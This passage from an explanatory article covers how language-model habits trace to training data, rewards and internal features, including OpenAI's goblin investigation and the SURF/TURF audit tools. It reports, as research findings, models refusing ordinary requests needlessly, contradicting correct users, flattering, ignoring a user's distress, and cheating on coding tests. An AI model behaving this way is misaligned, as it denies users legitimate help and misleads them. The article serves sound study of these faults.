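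Whether current models still fail depends on the model and how it is run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the models that answered more than a third of the altered riddles as if they contained a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly answered them literally and got 91 per cent of all the questions right. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, and developers have since released stronger ones. The failure was therefore still common in early 2026 among models that answered straight away, but the experiment does not show that a current model would fail if it reasoned first.

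Nearly every question that looks like a riddle has a trick, so one could argue that expecting one is sensible. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, even so, the models are not checking whether the question in front of them needs one. A model may also assume that the user has misremembered the riddle. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the wording is deliberate.

Frequency in the training text probably explains much of this behaviour, but not the frequency of short word sequences alone. The altered questions were new, so a model that treats them as trick questions must be responding to some resemblance to riddles. Fascendini and colleagues have not identified which features of the questions produce the effect. The trigger could be a stock phrase such as "How is that possible?" or something closer to a general concept of a riddle.

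### Facts that the training text mentions once

Models also state invented facts with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce a statistical account of such errors. They argue that pretraining leads to invented facts even if every statement in the training text is true, and that the number of facts the text mentions only once sets a lower limit on how often this happens.

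The argument runs as follows.

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Consider the task of judging whether a statement is valid, when half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random.
3. Any language model can serve as a judge. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise count it as an error.
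4. A poor judge must also generate errors, because of the inequality

   generation error ≥ 2 × (judging error) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true total probability. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because if the model gave these statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling it down or up would reduce the loss. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, nothing in it distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so a model with a small *δ* has to generate errors about such people.

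The fourth step treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The model will sometimes generate any error above the threshold. If valid statements fall below the threshold, a model with a small *δ* still gives the statements there roughly the right total probability. Errors vastly outnumber valid statements, so most of that probability goes to errors.

Alan Turing's method uses the share of samples that occurred exactly once to estimate how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. Suppose a text states Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and those of two private people once each. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears once, so about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source are likely to concern someone new.

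If *s* is this share and *N* is the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is

generation error ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

and it holds with at least 99 per cent probability. Take *s* as 20 per cent and *δ* as zero. With 100 million examples, the model must get at least 18.0 per cent wrong, but with one million the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7 per cent. With 10,000 the right-hand side is negative, so the bound gives no information. The common summary, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is accurate only for very large datasets.

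Kalai and colleagues argue that invented facts are inevitable only for purely pretrained models, though an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), seems to imply that they are inevitable in general. A program that looks up answers in a database and responds "I don't know" when it finds none would never invent anything. Such a program has a large *δ*, and post-training can move an assistant in that direction.

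The bound therefore can't explain why assistants still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, tested GPT-5 on 4,326 factual questions and took off a point for each error. The model's average score was 0.05 when the prompt did not mention scoring and 0.18 when the prompt explained the penalty for errors. The counts in the training text were the same in both cases, so some of the guessing depends on the instructions.

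Another objection is that the bound treats each fact as random and independent of the others, whereas many real facts follow partial patterns. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one makes a further assumption about the probabilities of those statements. Kalai and colleagues answer the general worry by citing later experiments that largely confirm the link between invented facts, facts seen once and calibration.

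Invented references are harder to explain by how often facts appear in the training text. Authors, journals and libraries repeat the titles of publications many times, so few titles should appear only once, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues note that this does not contradict a lower bound on how often models make things up. They suggest that the network may represent titles poorly, which is an explanation based on the network rather than the data.

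Differences between assistants are also hard to explain by how often a subject appears in the training text. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with a prompt that allowed them to answer "NA". The models invented information about anywhere from 0.5 per cent of the names (GPT-5-nano) to 92 per cent (a small Llama model). None of the species exists, so the models can't have differed in how often they had read about them. The difference must come from something else, such as post-training or the internal circuit that researchers have linked to invented facts.

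### Matching items for frequency

The shifts of 12 and 13 make a good comparison because they differ in frequency but not in difficulty. McCoy and colleagues found an even closer match in Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, a public collection of training text, the researchers counted 68 descriptions of the variant that adds "way", 46 for "ay", 26 for "yay", 8 for "hay" and none for "say". The models' accuracy at writing each variant broadly followed these counts.

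To test for an abstract concept, one does the opposite, varying the concept while keeping frequency equal. In the mail-order case, the firm might find that "my doorstep is empty" and "I have moved house" each occur 12 times in the fine-tuning conversations, and that staff replied to each with a refund three times. If the assistant now promises refunds in 60 per cent of new messages with the first phrase and 10 per cent of those with the second, the frequency of the phrases can't explain the difference, but a concept of lateness could. The firm must match refunds as well as occurrences, because a common phrase may rarely have led to a refund.

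The firm should also compare two phrases that mean lateness, one common in the conversations and one rare. If the common phrase leads to more refunds, frequency also has an effect. An assistant may well show both effects.

Matching is difficult. Few people outside a company can search its training text, so researchers use public collections instead. McCoy and colleagues counted how often tasks appeared in such collections and used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely each sentence was. Items that match on one measure may still differ in other ways, such as length or the words that tend to occur nearby.

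Statistical adjustment is an alternative to matching. Michaelov and colleagues estimated the effect of each of their three quantities while holding the other two constant, and similarity in meaning still had an effect. This is evidence that something beyond frequency and five-word sequences matters, but because they measured similarity with word vectors, it may only be a looser kind of word association.

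A third control removes the evidence from the input. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, yet each model consistently preferred certain shifts. Such a baseline shows which answers a model favours before the content of a question has any influence. The preferences differed between models that presumably learned from much the same web text, so the frequency of each shift on the web is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues stress that the distribution they infer summarises behaviour, and that the network need not store anything like it.

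### Why a good fit does not rule out a concept

Even if the firm's counts predicted the refund promises almost perfectly, that result could fit both the phrase model and the lateness model. People write "late" and "still waiting" because things are late, so a network that encodes lateness will also give these words probabilities that follow the counts. Any network that predicted the training text perfectly would do the same, whatever it computed internally. A close fit between counts and outputs therefore doesn't show how the network produces the outputs.

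Counts of short word sequences also can't capture some patterns. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", whereas the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". A program that chooses each word from only the previous two has the same input, "out of", in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Counting longer sequences would solve this example, but the amount of text needed grows exponentially with their length. A model that gets such sentences right over long distances must be using something other than short counts, though it may be as simple as a link between two pronouns.

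A model's answer can also depend on both a general procedure and frequency in the training text. In the cipher experiment, Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues took as a sign that it decoded in a more general way than the other models. Its accuracy still had a peak at a shift of 13. In terms of Bayes' rule, a better procedure sharpens the likelihood, but the prior still affects the answer whenever the likelihood leaves some doubt.

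Success on a matched test rules out only the counts that the researcher matched, so the model may still rely on another statistic. Steering or ablation provides stronger evidence for a concept, as in work on the mistaken answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

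## Auditing fine-tuning data and rewards

Models also pick up habits in post-training, and counts of web text are little help in tracing these. Someone tracing such a habit looks for a feature that nobody meant to teach but that happened to accompany the example answers or high rewards. The refund promises arose this way, because customers with late parcels nearly always used the same phrase.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

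Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = score(A) − score(B).

Raters mark which answer is better but not why. If the better answers also tend to contain some irrelevant word, the reward model may learn to reward the word itself. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, produced this effect deliberately with a harmless keyword. In new pairs with similar content, their reward model scored the answer with the keyword higher 76.9 per cent of the time. The language model that had marked the training pairs, however, usually preferred answers without it.

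Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, a score advantage of *d* multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(*d*/*β*). When *β* is small, a tiny advantage can change the odds a lot.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured a preference of about this size. They compared a purely pretrained Llama model with the assistant built from it, and found that use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words. When they asked people to choose between two scientific abstracts, people picked the one with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time. By the formula above, *d* is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. The odds of the favoured kind of abstract therefore rise about sevenfold if *β* is 0.05, and about 120-fold if *β* is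 0.02. These figures are only illustrations, because real training stops short of the optimum. Still, they make it plausible that a preference too slight for raters to notice could produce a conspicuous habit.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for the check to include them. Since the release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase was unlikely to be just a matter of employees noticing the words more, but the check did not identify the cause, and the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

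With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and most of it came from one place. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The ratio of mentions per response is therefore

(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78,

so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread more evenly. That is a good argument against the fashion as the whole cause. At this point, however, the prompt alone could still have been responsible, since it asks for playful language, and the people who choose Nerdy may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

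OpenAI then audited the rewards used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model generates answers and training favours those with high rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with those words. Because the comparison was within tasks, the result can't be explained by some tasks calling for goblins and also earning higher rewards.

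OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the datasets were independent and equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favour creatures about 1.3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets. But the goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. To test this, one could replace "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and score it again.

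The audit didn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without it. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, which rules out the explanation that the model was only following the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to other answers. This is plausible, but another reward or dataset in the same training run could have raised both rates. If both rates rose by the same proportion, the ratio between them would not have changed, so the 78-fold difference would have to come from the prompt's wording, users' questions or earlier training.

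A search of the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which rewards made goblins more common, the model's own answers became fine-tuning examples, and the next model learned the habit from them. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused that increase directly, so the habit must have been in the weights.

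### What the fixes did and did not test

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop provides little evidence about training, because it could have happened with no change to the model. If former Nerdy users had started seeing goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions in ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66 per cent.

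OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. For Codex, it added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred any mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction left the model's weights unchanged, as did the words OpenAI had added to DALL-E 2 users' prompts.

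OpenAI doesn't report a comparison of two models trained identically except for the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't give goblin rates for a model trained after both changes, and even those rates wouldn't show whether the reward or the reused answers mattered more. The Nerdy reward is still the best-supported explanation of where the habit came from, but the evidence for how it spread is weaker.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, came closest to running the missing experiment. They fine-tuned small open assistants on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then tested them with other prompts. They trained on example answers rather than with rewards, so their experiment doesn't fully match OpenAI's case.

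| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompts used in training | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model only under a persona prompt hardly spread the habit of mentioning goblins to its ordinary answers, even when the prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. But once a model mentioned goblins in ordinary answers, further training under persona prompts made it mention them more often both with and without those prompts, much as OpenAI saw. This suggests that the Nerdy reward may not have been enough alone to spread the habit, and that earlier examples full of goblins may have made the spread possible.

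Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network represents each prompt. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the network's average activations from those produced with no system prompt. Across four behaviours, including flattery and cheating on coding tests, habits learned under a more distant prompt tended to stay confined to that prompt (average correlation 0.72 in a Qwen model and 0.59 in a Llama model). If the same is true of GPT-5.4, the data and rewards explain why the model mentions goblins, and its representation of the Nerdy character helps to explain how far the habit spread.

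OpenAI reports no study of the network's internals, so it is also unclear exactly what the models learned. The mentions of raccoons and pigeons suggest that they learned something broader than the use of one word. The reward may have favoured each of these creatures separately, or the models may have generalised from goblins to a concept such as whimsical animals. In the second case, filtering for particular words might not stop the models from mentioning other creatures.

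### Whether reused answers strengthen a habit

In experiments, training a model on its predecessor's answers usually doesn't strengthen the predecessor's habits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen and Llama models a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on the answers of the one before. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples but faded when there were 26. In ten repeats of a run in which it had grown, each with a new random seed, it did not grow again.

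In preference training, by contrast, traits often grew from one round to the next when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model, each time treating its latest answers as better than the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in each round. Reusing goblin answers as examples therefore explains well how the habit survived from one GPT model to the next, but it explains less well why the habit grew. The growth would be easier to explain if each generation's rewards or preference data also favoured the habit.

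The experiments used small datasets and traits that researchers had planted. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which is less reassuring about biases in general, measured a gender gap in how well models identified people's occupations from biographies. The gap generally widened over repeated rounds of training on model-written text but stayed roughly level with human-written text.

Reward models may also pass habits between models from different companies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models gave higher scores to answers in the style of particular model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose answers are common in public preference data. This effect accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in reward rankings on average, but between 4 and 16 per cent for individual models.

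### Searching for unintended triggers

The goblin investigation started from a habit that people had already noticed. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one tool to find such habits and another to trace them to data. Post-training data is "chunky" because developers assemble it from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model may associate the behaviour with an incidental feature of its batch, and then produce that behaviour whenever the feature appears.

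The first tool, SURF, needs no access to the network's internals. It works as follows.

1. A researcher describes a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features from a long list, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the format of the answer".
3. The model under test answers, and an LLM judge scores how badly each answer shows the fault, from 0 to 100.
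4. Features that occur in the highest-scoring prompts get more weight, so the next round uses them more often.

SURF found odd failures in the leading models of late 2025. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. Given a list of things to do in different weather, GPT-5.1 wrote a program, apparently because the list kept repeating "if". Gemini 3 carried on reviewing code even though the comments in it showed that the user was in distress, and Grok 4.1 refused an ordinary request about a timetable.

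The table gives the share of the 75 final results of each search that really showed the fault, as Murray and colleagues report it.

| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Analysis that ignores distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
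| Contradicting a correct user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unneeded maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

A figure of 100 per cent means that the search found at least 75 needless refusals. A full search would try 108,000 prompts (15 runs of 20 rounds, with 360 prompts per round) and keep only the worst results, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use.

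The failures were repeatable, though. When the researchers reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled each version 100 times, the model still failed in tens of per cent of answers for most faults. Haiku's arithmetic failure had no obvious pattern. The model wrongly rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" every time in 20 trials, but never "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in the Claude models much rarer, so people using the Claude app would probably have seen fewer of them.

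### Linking the failures to data in an open model

The post-training data for Claude and GPT are private, so the link to particular batches is a conjecture for these models. Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1, has public training data containing about 940,000 example conversations. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe ten features of every prompt and ten of every answer in these examples. Given a faulty answer, TURF retrieves the 1,000 answer features in the data that most resemble the fault and counts how often each prompt feature occurs alongside them. The suspected trigger is the feature with the highest count among those of the prompt that produced the faulty answer.

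Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used formal language. TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 retrieved features to prompts with elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. For this behaviour, TURF linked 212 of the 1,000 retrieved features to prompts about who created an AI model.

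These counts can mislead because TURF does not adjust them for how common a feature is. If a third of all prompts used formal language, about 330 of the 1,000 would do so by chance. The lower count is more striking because only 220 examples teach Tülu 3 about its identity, so about 0.2 in 1,000 would appear by chance.

Murray and colleagues therefore also ran interventions. One batch of maths problems often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 per cent of its answers used sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50 per cent and its accuracy fell.

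Researchers retrained Tülu 3 on altered data to test where two of its habits came from. The model tends to end two-part maths answers with "I hope it is correct", and 93 per cent of the fine-tuning examples with that layout end the same way. Models trained without the phrase in their examples never used it, so pretraining alone was not the source. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, after training on about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Removing those questions, or adding similar ones about true inventions, made the false denials rarer. Both habits now have a tested data explanation, but there is still none for the goblins.

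An audit of examples covers only part of post-training. After learning from the examples, Tülu 3 went through preference training and reinforcement learning, which strengthened some of the habits and weakened others. Murray and colleagues could not find a rule that predicted which.

### Patterns that nobody searched for

OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because one researcher had noticed some. If that researcher had seen only mentions of raccoons, the first check might have found nothing. SURF also requires someone to describe the fault first. Because it builds its prompts from features of Tülu 3's training prompts, it may miss a trigger found only in another company's data.

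Searching for every overused word would produce many false alarms. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so it is more useful to compare the model's output with text that serves a similar purpose. "Frog" was one such false alarm, and it took a closer look at how the model used the word to rule it out as a tic.

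Some newer methods suggest which patterns to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six likely biases, including higher scores for padding and for prestigious-sounding language. Further training against such biases improved three reward models on tests of bias. But about 36 per cent of random 50-pair samples would contain no example of a bias that affects one pair in 50, and creature metaphors may well be rarer than that.

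A broader search can still find only the patterns it can express. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers, and without any hints it rediscovered known biases involving length and formatting. In one group of examples, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. That group may have had no such pattern, or it may have had one that the candidates could not describe. Some traits pass between models through data that shows no visible sign of them, so a search for words or styles would miss them. Influence functions avoid part of this problem because they don't need a description of what the examples have in common.

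## Finding and altering the internal features behind an output

OpenAI's audit connected the goblins to a reward but could not establish whether the models had learned a few words or a concept such as whimsical animals. To answer such a question, researchers have to look inside the network. They read the activations, hypothesize which feature leads to the output, and then alter that feature to see whether the output changes as predicted.

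### Reading the activations

A linear probe estimates from the activations *h* whether a concept is present:

P(concept present) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*))).

The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. The mail-order firm could use a few hundred messages that staff have sorted by whether the parcel was late. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a large catalogue of the information in networks' activations, including grammatical categories and sentence length. However, the network may not use the information that a probe can extract.

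A probe can also detect nearby words instead of the intended concept. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes to recover neighbouring tokens from the activations of Llama models. The activations at one token therefore carry information about the tokens around it, and a "lateness" probe might be detecting "still hasn't" a few words earlier, unless the firm's examples avoid that phrase. A further control is to give each word an arbitrary label and train a second probe to predict the labels. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first may have memorised words too.

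The logit lens needs no training. At the end of an ordinary run, a network multiplies its last activations by a matrix *U*, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary, to get a score (or logit) for each token. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied this final step to earlier layers:

scores at layer *ℓ* = *U* · norm(*h*_*ℓ*),

where norm rescales the activations as the network does before its last step. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the model would favour if it had to answer at that layer. According to Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, early layers often give common tokens, middle layers may give partial guesses, and late layers usually settle on the eventual output. But the lens can describe activations only in terms of tokens, and it assumes that earlier layers encode information in the same way as the last one.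 On some models, such as GPT-Neo, it gives extremely unlikely tokens at almost every layer.

Probes require a researcher to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that learns to approximate the activations as a sum of many directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *a* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the approximation closer while a penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. A person or another language model then labels each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. This can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but Barez and colleagues list several problems, including features that are never active, duplicates, and features that change when someone repeats the training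 with a different random seed. The approximation also loses some information. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Changing the activations

Steering replaces *h* with *h*′ = *h* + *αφ*. Suppose a layer has only two activations, *h* = (3, 1), and the lateness direction is *φ* = (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the feature is *φ*ᵀ*h* = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Steering with *α* = 2 gives *h*′ = (4.2, 2.6) and raises the strength to 4.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6*φ* from *h*, which gives (1.44, −1.08) and reduces the strength to zero.

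Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The firm could run its assistant on "Ten days now and my doorstep is empty", record the activations at one layer and token, and insert them at the same place while the assistant processes "Ten days now and my doorstep is painted". If the assistant now promises a refund, something in the copied activations leads to refunds. To find out whether it is lateness, the firm can copy only the part along the lateness direction:

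*h*′ = *h* + (*φ*ᵀ*h*_source − *φ*ᵀ*h*)*φ*.

In the two-number example, patching from a message with a lateness of 1.0 gives (2.04, −0.28).

Researchers often report how much of the difference in output between two inputs a patch restores. Suppose the assistant's score for "refund" minus its score for the usual alternative is 4 for the empty doorstep and −2 for the painted one. If patching raises the −2 to 2.5, it has restored (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 75 per cent, of the difference. Because the inserted values come from a real run, patching is less likely than steering to put the network in a state it would not otherwise reach. However, it requires two inputs that differ in no other way that matters.

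| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple formula can extract the concept | Whether the output depends on it |
| Logit lens | Which tokens a layer already favours | Concepts that match no token, and what later layers do |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned features are active | Whether the labels are right and what the features miss |
| Steering | More of the feature is enough to produce the behaviour | Whether the model normally produces it that way |
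| Ablation | The behaviour depends on the feature in the tested inputs | Whether general damage explains the change |
| Patching | A difference between two inputs acts through the chosen place | Which part of the copied activations matters |

Steering and ablation are worth doing together, because adding a "refund" direction might make any assistant promise refunds, even one whose promises normally depend on a memorised phrase.

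### Why Llama answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In 2024, many assistants answered that 9.8 is less than 9.11. *Monitor* (2024), from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, investigated this mistake in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open assistant. It examined single neurons, using descriptions that a language model had already written for all 458,752 neurons in one type of layer. Some of the neurons active on the question had descriptions about Bible verses, and others had descriptions about dates.

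One hypothesis is that a model may call 9.11 larger than 9.8 because it treats the numbers as Bible verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar. When Transluce removed the neurons associated with Bible verses from the computation, the model's accuracy at comparing numbers rose by 21 percentage points.

That is good evidence that those neurons contributed to the errors. It is weaker evidence about what the neurons represent. Section numbers and software versions follow the same order as verses, and a neuron that responds to all such numbering would probably have its most striking examples in the Bible, which is full of it. The model may also just compare 11 with 8 as whole numbers. A researcher could separate these explanations by changing the number before the point:

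| Comparison | Could be a date | Could be a verse | 11 is more than 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40.8 and 40.11 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 175.8 and 175.11 | No | No | Yes |

No month or day has the number 40, and no book of the Bible has 175 chapters. "Bible verses" would be the wrong description of what the verse neurons do if the mistake were just as common in the last row and removing those neurons corrected it there too.

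The choice of test questions also matters. If the number with fewer decimal places were always the right answer, any change that made the model choose shorter numbers more often would raise its accuracy. The test should therefore include both pairs such as 9.12 and 9.8, where the shorter number is larger, and pairs such as 9.12 and 9.1, where it is smaller. As another check, the model could be asked which of two verses comes first. If the removed neurons encode verse order, removing them should make those answers worse.

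Even if the neurons passed all these tests, that would not show that the Bible in the training text caused the mistake. A model trained without it might have learned the same ordering from dates or version numbers and made the same error through other neurons. The leading models of late 2026 do far harder mathematics, so the comparison is no longer a useful test of their ability.

### The seahorse emoji

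When asked for a seahorse emoji in 2025, many assistants produced a fish or a horse, corrected themselves, and produced another wrong emoji, sometimes repeatedly. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, has no seahorse emoji. Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, examined the failure with the logit lens in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). In the late layers, the activations looked like a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", which would be the right representation for producing the emoji if it existed.

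Brian Huang's explanation, which appears in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, covers the last step. A token's score depends on how well its row of the matrix *U* matches the final activations. If the activations are roughly the sum of a seahorse part *s* and an emoji part *e*, and *u* is the token's row, then

score = *u*ᵀ(*s* + *e*) = *u*ᵀ*s* + *u*ᵀ*e*.

With made-up numbers, the scores might be as follows.

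| Possible output | Match with "seahorse" | Match with "emoji" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "seahorse" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fish emoji | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Car emoji | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A seahorse emoji would have scored 9, but none exists, so the fish scores highest. Once the fish is in the text, the model can process it like any other text and recognise it as a fish. The target is still a seahorse emoji, so the model assembles much the same combination and fails again.

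Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that this differs from an ordinary invented fact because the model's knowledge is correct and only its output vocabulary falls short, so more factual training data would not help. The argument is right about the output step but goes too far. A model that says the emoji exists has got a fact wrong, and training it on the correct fact could lead it to answer "there isn't one" without any change to its vocabulary. The lack of a single token is also not enough to cause the failure. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, Llama splits "northeastern" into four tokens, yet language models have no trouble writing the word. No sequence of tokens, however, would display a seahorse emoji.

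The logit lens also doesn't explain why the model treats the emoji as real. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from Vogel. Models may have picked up the belief from the many people who share it, or they may have generalised, as people do, from the number of other sea animals in Unicode. Matt Sephton's *Long time no sea* (2026) describes people who remember the emoji as a small animal with a curled tail, usually facing left. Sephton did find a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a Toshiba word processor from 1988, but according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)*, people are almost certainly picturing something else.

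False memories in the training text could explain why a model answers that the seahorse emoji exists, and the combination in the late layers explains why a fish appears when the model tries to write one. These explanations are compatible because they cover different behaviours. False memories and guessing, however, are competing explanations of the belief that the emoji exists. A researcher could test them by asking about other sea animals that have no emoji and for which hardly anyone claims to remember one. If models affirmed those emojis equally often, guessing would be enough to explain the seahorse too.

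Newer models are a poor test of this because the web now contains many articles about the failure. A model that answers correctly may have learned the answer from those articles.

The late-layer explanation also needs to be tested by intervention, because the logit lens reads the model's activations without changing them. If the explanation is right, subtracting the emoji direction should make the model write "seahorse" as a word. Patching in the seahorse part from another sentence when the model is about to write a car emoji should make a sea creature emoji more likely. If neither happened, the combination the lens shows would be a poor guide to how the model chooses its output.

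### Familiar names and invented answers

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant model. The researchers built a more interpretable substitute for the network from sparse features, traced how the features affected one another, and tested their conclusions by changing the features' activity in the original model. A group of features that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit.

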